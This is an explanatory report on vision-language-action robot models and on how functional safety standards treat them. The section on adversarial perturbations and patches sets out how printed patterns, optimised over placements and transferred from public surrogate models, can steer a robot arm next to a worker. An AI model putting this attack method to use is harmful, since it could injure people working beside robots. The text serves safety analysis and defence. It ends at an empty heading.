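# Vision-language-action robots, adversarial perception and functional safety standards

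## How these robots work and what functional safety means

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs robot movements. Most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer has programmed, often behind a fence. A VLA model replaces the program with a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, trained on images and text from the internet and recordings of robots at work. The same arm can then switch from clearing a table to packing parcels without new code.

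Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective control systems working correctly, such as the light curtain that stops a press when a hand breaks the beam. The two most important standards for robots are IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical and programmable protective systems in general, and ISO 13849, from the International Organization for Standardization, which covers machinery. Both assume that someone can specify in advance what a protective system must do, and that it fails only because a part breaks or its design contains an error. Vision-language-action (VLA) robots fit these assumptions poorly. Experiments show that altering what the camera sees can alter the robot's motion, even when every component works as built. Whether the standards can cover such a robot depends partly on how it converts images into movement.

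For example, a robot arm might be bolted to the floor beside a packing table, with one camera above the table and another on the arm's wrist. A VLA model controls the arm, following the instruction "take everything out of the box and put it in the tray". A worker at the same table cuts open each carton, slides it to the arm and carries away the full trays, so the worker's hands and head come within the arm's reach many times an hour. The cartons come from outside suppliers, who choose the printing and labels on them.

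Little in this example is speculative. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers trials of OpenVLA and other models on a real UR5, a common industrial arm that reaches 85 centimetres and lifts five kilograms. According to a testimonial on the website of Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, one of its partners runs its models at customer sites where robots pack e-commerce orders.

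### From image to movement

The robot reads its cameras, runs the model and moves its arm, repeating this cycle until the task ends. OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters and public weights, is a simple example. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues trained it on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). The camera supplies one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders, one trained to relate images to text and one stronger on spatial detail, divide the image into small squares and turn each square into a vector of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language backbone, Meta's Llama 2, then processes them together with the instruction.

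OpenVLA outputs action tokens where a chatbot would output words. A movement has seven dimensions: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. Kim and colleagues divided the range of each dimension into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token, overwriting the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary. The backbone picks one bin per dimension, and software converts the seven choices back into numbers that the arm's controller can follow. The cycle runs about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) makes explicit that each action depends only on the current image and the instruction, not on earlier frames.

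The bins span only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data, so no single command can exceed that range. This limits how far the robot moves in one step, but the limit comes from past demonstrations and doesn't depend on where a worker is standing. It also applies to each step separately, so forty permitted steps in the wrong direction can still move the hand across the table.

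Discrete tokens are better suited to language models than to motor control. The π0 family of models, from Physical Intelligence, generates continuous movements instead, which *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) treats as the main difference between the two designs. In *π0* (2024), Black, Brown and colleagues attached a second, smaller network, called the action expert, to a vision-language model with three billion parameters. The combined model takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a sequence of 50 future actions generated at once.

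The action expert produces the chunk by flow matching, a method borrowed from image generation. During training, engineers take a demonstrated chunk $A$, mix it with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and obtain a noisy chunk $A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau A$. They then train the network to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$ that leads from the noise to the demonstration. In operation there is no demonstration to start from, so the model begins with pure noise and follows its own predictions in ten small steps:

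$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

Here $v$ is the trained network and $o$ is its input (images, instruction and joint angles). After ten steps the noise has become a smooth trajectory. Two runs on the same image can produce somewhat different movements because they start from different noise. This method has no bins, so it also lacks the limit on step size that bins incidentally impose, and an engineer would have to add one.

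Chunks make motion smooth, at up to 50 commands a second, but they also delay the robot's response to changes around it. At that rate, a chunk of 50 actions lasts one second. Developers usually execute only part of a chunk before the model computes a new one, but during that part the arm follows a plan based on an old image. If the worker reaches into the box during that time, the policy cannot react until the next image.

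Later models in the family keep this structure and enlarge it. *π*0.6* (2025) describes an action expert of 860 million parameters that outputs joint angles and gripper commands at 50 hertz, while a slower process in the same model names the next sub-task in words. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) added short-term visual memory and gave the model pictures of what the scene should look like a moment later, which a separate image generator draws from the current camera view. The architecture suggests that a misleading object on the table could affect π0.7 twice, once through the camera and once through the generated picture, but the experiments did not test this.

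Many models use an encoder, projector and backbone in sequence, but not all do. NEO-VLA, a two-billion-parameter model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia, has no separate vision encoder and feeds pixels almost directly into the backbone, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a Chinese news report on its release. The model's developers argue that separate encoders discard the edges, depth and local geometry that robots need for precise handling.

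### The leading models and where they work

Companies mostly test VLA models on tasks they choose themselves, so the models can't be strictly ranked as of late 2026, but a few stand out. Google DeepMind released one of these, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA model. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix, reports company figures showing that success rates across more than 200 real tasks rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the task. Only DeepMind's robotics partners have access to the model.

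Physical Intelligence's π0.7, with about five billion parameters, follows instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. It folds boxes and operates an espresso machine without extra training for those tasks. *ScaleVLA* (2026) presents a model of 552 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times the size of π0.7, and trains only the action head, leaving the backbone unchanged.

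Some developers split the work between two models. In its July announcement of the previous generation, Google DeepMind (2026) paired a VLA model for humanoids and two-armed robots with a reasoning model that talks to people and plans tasks lasting several minutes. The company uses the same division in its best-known factory trial, in which humanoid robots sort metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The reasoning model tracks the workflow, and the VLA model moves the arms and hands. DeepMind reports a 96% success rate but, according to Phoenix, has not disclosed the number of attempts.

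*What if robots could share the same brain?* (Wu, 2026) describes robots moving beyond car plants into logistics warehouses and retail pharmacies. People walk about in these places and the stock changes daily, which makes a VLA model both attractive and worrying. The most systematic check on industrial readiness is a Siemens study, *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), which assessed 324 robot models, including VLA models, against 149 criteria that included safety, response time and cost. It found maturity "limited and uneven", with even the best models meeting only a fraction of the criteria. A language model made most of the 48,276 individual judgements and human experts checked its reliability, so the overall findings deserve more weight than any single score. The survey predates Gemini Robotics 2.5 and π0.7.

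### Adversarial perturbations and patches

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed or chosen to make a model give a wrong output. For a VLA robot the input is usually the camera image and the output is a movement. Write $x$ for the image, $c$ for the instruction, $\pi$ for the learned policy and $\delta$ for the change. The attacker looks for

$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(\pi(x+\delta,\, c),\; a\big)$$

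where $a$ is the correct action, $L$ measures how far the robot's action departs from it, and $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the change. With a small $\varepsilon$ every pixel shifts by an amount too slight for a person to notice. An attacker who wants one particular wrong movement, and not merely any wrong movement, minimises the distance to that movement instead.

Anyone who has the weights can find such changes because a VLA model is a chain of differentiable functions, from encoder through projector and backbone to action. They can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the error, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat. Training uses the same kind of calculation but adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

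Shifting every pixel of a live video stream requires access to the robot's software or its cables. An adversarial patch does not. It is a printed or displayed pattern that acts as an adversarial perturbation when a camera sees it, and the limit on it concerns area: the pattern may have any colours at all but must stay small. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the image that reaches the model as

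$$\tilde{x} = (1-M)\odot x + M \odot R(\delta; T), \qquad \text{area}(\delta) < \rho$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the patch covers the scene and 0 elsewhere, $R(\delta;T)$ is the patch after a shift, rotation or skew $T$, the symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\rho$ is the largest area allowed. The attacker then searches for the single pattern that does the most damage on average over many images and many random placements:

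$$\delta^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\text{area}(\delta)<\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\big[J(\tilde{x};\pi)\big]$$

with $J$ standing for the harm to the task or the deviation in the action. The average is what makes the pattern practical. A patch optimised for one photograph would stop working as soon as the carton lay at a different angle, whereas one optimised over thousands of placements has a chance of working wherever the carton happens to land.

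In the box-unpacking cell, the patch could be a sticker on a carton. The supplier would deliver the carton, the worker would put it on the table, and the robot's camera would feed the image of the sticker to the model. A firewall wouldn't block the attack, because the network would carry only an ordinary camera image. The equations leave out ink, glare and lens blur, so a pattern that works in simulation may fail on cardboard.

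Computing the patch is a separate matter from delivering it. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the weights of the very model that runs the robot. This is realistic for OpenVLA, which anyone can download, and less so for Gemini Robotics 2.5. In a black-box attack the attacker lacks the weights and may compute the patch on a substitute, or surrogate, in the hope that it transfers to the target. Lu and colleagues offer an explanation of why it might. They compared the visual features that two VLA models compute from the same images and found that a single linear map from one set to the other accounted for about 65% of the variance. If such a map $A$ exists, with an error that changes by at most $\varepsilon_E$ between the clean and the patched image, then

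$$\|\Delta g\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\| - \varepsilon_E$$

where $\Delta z$ is how far the patch moves the surrogate's features, $\Delta g$ is how far it moves the target's, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the factor by which the map shrinks its weakest direction. A large enough push on the surrogate must then move the target too.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it depends on the weakest direction of the map, while the evidence concerns the strongest ones, along which the two models agree almost perfectly. Lu and colleagues conclude that the shared part is low-dimensional. If so, some directions barely carry over, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero, and the inequality guarantees almost nothing about a patch that pushes along them. A shift in features also doesn't always change the robot's movement. The argument still shows that keeping the weights secret offers uncertain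 protection, especially where a company has fine-tuned a public model and left most of it unchanged. A design like NEO-VLA, which has no separate encoder, may share less with the usual surrogates.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

Engineers who certify machines start with the injury and work back to its causes. Their terms come largely from IEC 61508. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats the definitions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition of that report. Harm means injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving arm. A hazardous event is an occurrence that may lead to harm, such as the arm swinging towards the tray while the worker is leaning over it. Risk combines the probability of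 harm with its severity.

Hazard analysis identifies how a machine can cause harm and how much risk reduction each hazard needs. It covers the intended use and any misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. Designers then reduce the risk in a fixed order. They first make the machine safer by design, for instance with a lighter arm and a gripper without sharp edges. Next they add guards and protective devices, which is the step functional safety belongs to. They rely on warnings and instructions only after that.

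A safety function brings a machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. For example, one safety function might stop the arm if the floor scanner detects a person within one metre, and another might use a circuit to keep the arm below a set speed. Designers must identify the hazardous event before they can design the function. IEC 61508 also distinguishes the equipment, the control system that operates it, and the safety-related system that performs the safety functions. In the box-unpacking cell, the equipment is the arm, the control system is the VLA model with its motion controller, and the safety-related system is the scanner with its own safety controller and the arm's brakes. The cell can therefore have several safety functions without the VLA model performing any of them.

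The safe state is a condition in which the hazard is controlled. For a fixed arm this is usually standstill with the power removed, whereas a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. Even for the arm there are exceptions, since brakes that lock while a hand is trapped against the table keep the hand trapped. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

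- **Stop category 0** removes power from the motors at once. The brakes engage and the arm halts wherever its momentum takes it. This depends least on software, but nothing controls the path during the last few centimetres.
- **Stop category 1** keeps the power on while the controller brakes the arm in an orderly way, then removes it.
- **Stop category 2** brakes the arm in the same way but leaves the power on, so that the arm holds its position and can resume quickly. Something must then check that it really stays still.

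An emergency stop must be of category 0 or 1.

Safety functions can themselves fail, and the standards classify these failures by cause. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because a component has degraded, as when a relay contact in one cell welds shut. Across many relays, such failures follow stable statistics, so an engineer can calculate a rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer entered the scanner's protective zone ten centimetres too short, every cell with that software has the gap until somebody changes the design. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, functional safety first focused on hardware faults and shifted towards systematic ones when software took over protective tasks.

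For random failures, the main measure is PFHD, the probability per hour that a safety function fails dangerously, meaning that it would not act when needed. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, though machinery uses only the first three. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL), from a to e. For functions that are needed continuously or often, the two scales correspond as follows.

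| PFHD (per hour) | SIL | PL | Average time to one dangerous failure, running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | 1 to 11 years |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 11 to 38 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 38 to 114 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The figures apply to one safety function on one machine. A thousand packing cells that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate four million hours, so at the weak end of PL d about four of them would lose the function in a year. Most of those losses would injure nobody, because the arm would also have to be moving toward someone at the time. The 96% success rate from the Mercedes-Benz lines measures bracket sorting, so it isn't comparable with these figures, since a dropped bracket is rarely a danger.

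PFHD covers only random hardware failures. No comparable calculation exists for design errors, so the standards require methods that make them less likely, such as written specifications, reviews, restricted programming techniques and tests. A grade such as PL d therefore indicates both a failure rate and the use of these methods. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, treats this pairing of random hardware failures with systematic software faults as central to the functional safety tradition.

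An adversarial patch on a carton fits the definition of a systematic cause better than that of a random one. No part has degraded, and the same pattern in the same view tends to provoke the error again on every arm that runs the same weights. Only a design change removes the weakness. Flow matching starts from noise, so the exact movement varies from run to run, but engineers cannot look up an hourly failure rate for that noise or for someone's decision to print the patch. Engineers customarily treat deliberate attacks as a matter of security, a separate discipline with its own standards. Feng and colleagues doubt that this separation works for robots that act on sensor data, because a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same perception error and therefore the same arm movement.

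## What the safety standards say about learned components

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469 in 2024, when manufacturers were already putting trained models into machines and had little guidance on how to specify or check them. In the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, the committee states that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. The document is a technical report, so it gives advice but sets no requirements, and nobody can certify a robot against it. It still matters because IEC has based the scope of the next edition of IEC 61508 on its categories.

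The difficulty starts with the specification. In conventional development, engineers write down what the software must do, write the software, and check it against the specification. With a trained model, the data determine the behaviour, and the written goal may be vague. At the packing cell, the instruction "take everything out of the box and put it in the tray" may be the only description of the task, and no document states what the arm should do when a plastic strap catches on the gripper. The committee notes that a vague specification undermines even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, and that complex, incompletely defined surroundings create an uncertainty "beyond the scope of current functional safety assessments".

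### The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The technical report sorts uses of AI on two scales. The usage level, from A1 to D, describes how close the AI comes to a safety function. The technology class, from I to III, describes the extent to which engineers know how to show that the AI meets safety requirements. The usage levels apply to the packing cell as follows.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the packing cell |
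|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | A network that spots a hand in the camera image and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without making such decisions | A network that checks the floor scanner for a dirty lens |
| B1 | Helps to develop the safety-related system, and the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that generates the stopping logic |
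| B2 | Helps to develop it, and the function cannot decide automatically | A tool that generates part of a warning display |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model whose movements make the safety function act more often |
| D | Stays outside and has no impact on the safety function | A model on a separate computer that reads shipping labels for the stock database |

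Engineers can develop and review class I technology entirely under existing standards. This class includes linear formulas with coefficients set by hand, and may include models that engineers can analyse and verify after training. For class II, existing standards cover part of the work, and engineers can identify extra methods for the rest. For class III, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk enough.

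The extra work in class II covers three stages: acquiring data, training the model and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, find methods that achieve them and set criteria for accepting the result. For a network that detects hands, they might require training images of every glove colour in use, a minimum detection rate on images not used in training, and a maximum delay between image and stop signal. They then combine these criteria in an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

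A single model can contain elements of several classes. In OpenVLA, the code that converts the seven chosen bins back into numbers and the underlying mathematical libraries are ordinary software, which engineers could review as class I. But the committee considers deep learning models "more likely" to belong to class II or III, and reviewing the libraries doesn't make OpenVLA's seven billion trained weights any easier to verify.

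Class III describes today's VLA models better than class II. A hand detector has one output, which a tester can compare with the truth, but a VLA model accepts an open-ended range of instructions, and for most of them many different movements would be correct. A manufacturer could argue for class II by allowing only a single instruction, a single table and a fixed range of cartons. It would still need a method for showing how the arm moves when a carton looks unlike any in the tests, which narrowing the task doesn't provide. The boundary between the classes also depends on what people know, so a new verification method could move an unchanged model from class III to class II.

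The report's classification table combines the two scales. At levels A1 to C, existing standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", and class III has no known solution. At level D, the risk reduction concepts of existing standards apply to all three classes. According to a footnote, the model must finish learning during development at levels A1 to C but may continue learning in service at level D. A company could therefore let its packing arms learn from each day's work only at level D, whatever the class of the model.

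### Level C or level D for the packing arm

The VLA model at the packing table performs no safety function, which rules out level A, and is not used to develop one, which rules out level B. Whether it falls under level C or D matters a great deal, because at level D a manufacturer can use the model with ordinary scanners, safety controllers and brakes, whereas a class III model at level C has no recognised route to acceptance.

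The committee's example suggests C. It concerns AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often a safety system has to act. Whether a VLA model does this depends on the safety function. A floor scanner that stops the arm whenever somebody comes within one metre is triggered mainly by people walking about, whereas a circuit that stops the arm whenever it exceeds a set speed is triggered by the arm's movements, which the model directs. The worker at the packing table comes within reach many times an hour, so a one-metre rule would keep halting the work. The cell would therefore have to rely heavily on speed and force limits, which are the functions that the model's movements trigger.

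More frequent demands can wear out the safety function itself. Suppose each protective stop opens a contactor, a heavy-duty switch that cuts power to the motors. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the current text of the machinery standard IEC 62061, covers the relation between the number of operations and the mean time to dangerous failure, which engineers write as

$$\text{MTTF}_D = \frac{B_{10D}}{0.1\, n_{op}}$$

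Here $B_{10D}$ is the number of operations after which 10% of such components have failed dangerously, and $n_{op}$ is the number of operations per year. In a cell that runs 4,000 hours a year with two stops an hour, a contactor with a $B_{10D}$ of 1.3 million operates 8,000 times a year, and its mean time to dangerous failure is 1,625 years. The VLA model can raise the rate to twenty stops an hour without sending any messages to the safety controller, and the mean time to dangerous failure then falls to about 163 years.

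There is still a serious case for level D. The committee assigns that level where "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" prevent any impact, and gives the example of a sandbox or hypervisor, software that keeps programs apart on a shared computer. A packing cell can provide stronger separation with a safety controller that runs on its own hardware and uses nothing from the model. Designers can also assume the worst case, with the most stops, the highest speed and the heaviest carton, and choose components that meet the target under those conditions.

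The effect of demand rate on risk also supports this argument, because the committee's example is stronger for a chemical plant than for a packing table. In a chemical plant, where a protective valve may act once in ten years, the rate of hazardous events is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability that the valve fails when needed, so doubling the demands doubles the risk. Machinery standards mostly assume frequent use. The main body of IEC 62061 concerns safety functions in high or continuous demand, for which designers limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFHD). If a function's PFHD is low enough under the worst-case number of stops, a few extra stops make little difference.

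This works only if something enforces the assumed maximum. A month of logged stops is not enough, because a printed pattern on a carton might cause many more. The safety controller could count stops and lock the arm after too many, and it could enforce the speed that designers used to calculate the stopping distance. ISO 13849-1 also allows a simple architecture with one channel and periodic self-tests. Its standard calculation assumes that the tests run at least 100 times as often as the demands, unless the test takes place at the moment of demand. Without that exception, twenty demands an hour would require at least 2,000 tests an hour.

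The same VLA model can belong to different levels in different robot cells. Behind a fence with an interlocked gate, the main safety function acts when a person opens the gate, and the model has almost no influence on that, so level D is reasonable. At the shared packing table, level C is the natural starting point. A manufacturer could argue for level D by putting a safety-rated limit on every quantity the model can influence, including the number of stops. The committee left it open to interpretation whether limited influence counts as "no impact". In its discussion of automation, it suggests adding a second safety system and places this arrangement at "Usage Level C or D".

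The committee also states that level C includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is "not critical to the level of acceptable risk". A strict reading would make such a model unacceptable merely because nobody can verify it, which would be strange. The committee describes both the scheme and its table as examples, so a certifier could depart from them with good reasons. The table is better read as evidence of what safety experts did not know how to do in 2024 than as a prohibition.

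### IEC 61508, edition 3

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. For the third, IEC has adopted the technical report's classes and calls them "software technology classes". IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is the draft of Part 1, which sets the general requirements. National committees received it for a vote in February 2025. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, put the same wording out for comment.

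Class III software is not on that list. It appears only in a note that allows designers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs class I, II or III algorithms. A manufacturer could therefore assign a SIL for random faults in the processor that runs a VLA model, but have nothing comparable for the movements the model generates.

IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, doesn't agree with Part 1. It lists class I, then "class II and III", and attaches no condition to either. BSI's consultation page for Part 3 contains the same list. The foreword to Part 3 limits everything on AI to references to external guidance, so class III would enter the scope with no requirements of its own. This counts against reading the list as a sign that IEC 61508 is about to admit VLA models into safety functions. The mismatch also looks like an editing error. Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17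 of Part 4 for the definitions of the classes, while Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In IEC's draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines a way of checking the output of software tools.

Design errors have no calculable failure rate, so under IEC 61508 a manufacturer may claim the target failure rate for a safety function once it has met all the standard's requirements. IEC bases those requirements on practical experience in industry, which has long used relays and conventional code. Class III software has no agreed list of requirements, so a manufacturer that claimed SIL 2 for a VLA model would have nothing to support the claim.

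All of this concerns software inside a safety-related system. The Part 1 draft would be an obstacle for a company that relied on the VLA model itself to keep the arm away from hands, but not for one that left the model in the ordinary control system and used a scanner, a speed monitor and brakes for protection. The scope clause refers to the technology classes but not the usage levels, so the dispute over usage levels C and D doesn't decide whether IEC 61508 applies to the cell. The standard covers the protective equipment in either case, and the VLA model is one of the things that equipment has to protect people from.

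The third edition of IEC 61508 was close to publication in late 2026. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June, and voting on the final drafts of Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November, but both parts were still listed as in development. *Standards Development*, a web page by the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The November vote makes that date plausible, although the same page dates the 2025 drafts a year too late.

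IEC's public summaries of the final drafts do not settle the question of class III. For Part 1, IEC announces a clarification of AI in the scope, but it does not reproduce the list of classes and relies on external guidance for the details. For Part 3, the list of changes contains no AI requirements. It includes an annex on "data driven systems", whose headings in the 2025 draft concern systems with configurable parameters rather than machine learning. An example of such a system is a controller that engineers adapt to a site by filling in a table.

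Class II software thus depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which BSI describes as the work of a joint group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508. The series covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from a system controlled by AI. The packing cell falls into the third category. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was only a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute. Texts often change substantially after that stage, so IEC may publish the third edition of IEC 61508 before the series it relies on is complete. The scope of TS 22440 includes all types of AI, so it may eventually be of some use for class III, but the 2025 draft of IEC 61508-1 refers to it only for class II.

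### The standards for robots and machinery

A company building the packing cell would normally start with ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, rather than IEC 61508. ISO revised it in 2025. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the new edition with the 2011 edition clause by clause and found that the design chapter had roughly tripled in size, with new material on software limits, secure communication and cybersecurity.

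The new edition divides robots into two classes, which are unrelated to the technology classes for AI. A Class I robot has a moving arm of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II. Safety functions need PL b or SIL 1 for Class I, and PL d or SIL 2 for Class II. The 2011 edition required PL d or SIL 2 for every robot, so the change lets makers of Class I robots use cheaper protection. A UR5 weighs about 18 kilograms and so falls into Class II on its mass alone.

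Mass, force and speed describe what an arm could do to a person in a collision. They don't depend on how the controller chooses movements, so a UR5 controlled by a VLA model and a UR5 that repeats a fixed path belong to the same class and need the same grade of protection. That makes sense for the severity of an injury but not for its likelihood, because an engineer can check in advance how close a fixed path comes to the worker. ISO 10218 leaves the manufacturer to assess likelihood. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2011 edition listed six areas to consider in the risk assessment, whereas the new one has a single requirement to assess the risk under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery.

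Several safety functions in the new edition suit a VLA robot well. Designers can have the safety system monitor the arm's speed, verify that it stays at a standstill, limit its stopping time and distance, and restrict the space in which it may move. These functions measure only the arm's motion, so a speed monitor stops an arm that moves too fast whether the cause is a programming error, an odd sample of noise in flow matching or a sticker on a carton. The standard also shifts from "collaborative robot" to "collaborative application", since an arm that is harmless with a sponge in its gripper may be dangerous with a knife. A VLA robot can receive a new instruction every few minutes, so its application changes far more often than the standard's separation of design from use implies.

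Other parts fit less well. The edition defines terms such as "task program" and "program verification". A VLA arm has a task, but no program contains its path, so an engineer can't inspect the path before the arm moves. The rules for setting safety parameters call for checksums, short codes that reveal whether somebody has altered a setting. An engineer could also use a checksum to confirm that a file of model weights is the one the manufacturer tested, but it wouldn't show how the model responds to an unfamiliar image.

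ISO 10218 also does not cover all the places where VLA developers hope to use their robots. It excludes consumer products for the home, medical robots and service robots that interact with the public. It therefore does not cover the kitchens and bedrooms where Physical Intelligence tested π0.7, and it may not cover a retail pharmacy if the robot deals with customers. Whether it covers arms on wheels is unclear from the comparison by Hartmann and colleagues, who describe a new definition of industrial robots that includes mobile platforms but list applications involving mobile platforms among the exclusions.

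ISO 10218 refers to ISO 13849-1:2023 and IEC 62061 for how to build the safety functions. The two standards use different methods to reach the same reduction in risk. Neither offers an easy way to avoid IEC 61508 when a safety function is learned. IEC 62061 leaves the design of complex programmable electronics to IEC 61508 and standards linked to it, and counts even a microcontroller board as complex. A graphics processor that runs a neural network is far more complex than that. A machine builder who wanted to use a trained network to detect hands would therefore still face the class II requirements and TS 22440.

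This route may also take time to become available. The March 2026 text of IEC 62061 cites the IEC 61508 series as a whole without a date, but cites Parts 2 and 3 in their 2010 editions. Under the citation rules, a dated reference applies only to the edition cited, so wherever IEC 62061 relies on the dated Part 3, the new edition will change nothing for machine builders until IEC amends IEC 62061 again.

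Humanoids and other robots that must balance fall when their power is cut. ISO is drafting a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1, but its requirements are not yet settled. Designers can keep AI out of a fixed arm's safety function because brakes and gravity bring the arm to rest once the power is cut, but a balancing robot stays safe only while its balance controller works. If that controller is a trained network, it helps maintain the safe state, and its usage level rises from C or D to A1.

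Standards for road vehicles have gone further. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when every component works but the function isn't good enough, as when a camera system misreads a scene. This describes a robot arm misled by a patch better than random hardware failure or a coding error does. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, ISO 21448 already contains material on AI, including an annex on machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adds a life cycle for AI in cars. Developers derive safety requirements for the model, analyse and verify the dataset, and assemble the evidence into an assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. After release they collect data from the field, re-evaluate the argument and approve the model again when they retrain it. A robot manufacturer could use most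 of these steps for a packing arm, and the repeated approval would suit models that developers update often. But a car maker only has to assure driving, whereas a VLA robot may get a different task with the next instruction. ISO/PAS 8800 is also a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full standard, and neither document applies to industrial robots.

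## How standards and EU law treat deliberate attack

An adversarial patch on a carton is a deliberate attack, but it doesn't tamper with the networks, software or stored data that security specialists mostly protect, so safety engineers and security specialists might each expect the other to deal with it. The standards largely don't assign responsibility for such attacks. EU law makes the manufacturer responsible, with several qualifications.

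### Malicious inputs in ISO/IEC TR 5469

In clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards text), the committee distinguishes inputs that break software from inputs that leave the software intact but make the model compute a wrong answer. In a buffer overflow, an example of the first kind, an attacker sends more data than a program has reserved memory for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. For such attacks, the committee refers engineers to established security standards, including IEC 62443, the series on industrial control system security. For inputs of the second kind, such as adversarial patches, the committee considers best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems "not sufficient".

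Its general advice is to add a supervision function that takes over when it detects a safety problem. At the packing table, the speed monitor and the scanner could fill this role. The committee also lists defences inside the model. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to give the right output anyway. They can also filter the image to remove the perturbation, or alter it at random, such as by resizing it. None of these defences is dependable. The filters MagNet and Defense-GAN have both failed in some scenarios. Attackers can prepare for random alterations by optimising a pattern over many of them, just as they optimise a patch over many placements on a carton.

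The committee accepts that engineers may sometimes omit protection if the only possible victims are also the possible attackers. That exception might apply to a hobbyist who works alone with a robot arm, but not to the packing table, where a supplier could print the pattern and the worker would stand next to the arm.

A note limits the technical report to keeping a system functionally safe while an AI-specific threat is present. The report does not cover how to control the malevolent action itself, so it gives no advice on measures such as vetting carton suppliers or covering unfamiliar labels before the camera sees them.

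Two more notes state that the properties that protect against malicious inputs "are contradictory to" those that ensure functional safety. This is too strong as a general rule, since a speed monitor on separate hardware helps against both attacks and accidents. But some conflicts do exist, and the committee's text suggests two. It describes the behaviour of a well-tested safety function as ideally deterministic and repeatable, whereas the defence of random resizing makes a network respond differently to the same picture. A hand detector with this defence might spot a hand on one run and miss it on the next, and a tester might be unable to reproduce the miss. The committee also warns that training data added to reduce one risk can weaken measures against others. For example, a detector trained to ignore strange printed patterns might start to ignore a hand in a patterned glove.

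Updates also cause a conflict. When somebody publishes a new attack, a security engineer wants to retrain the model and install it the same day, but a safety engineer wants to repeat the tests first because the retrained model may behave differently on ordinary cartons. The committee leaves such conflicts to decisions about the system as a whole.

### Whether a security standard covers a printed patch

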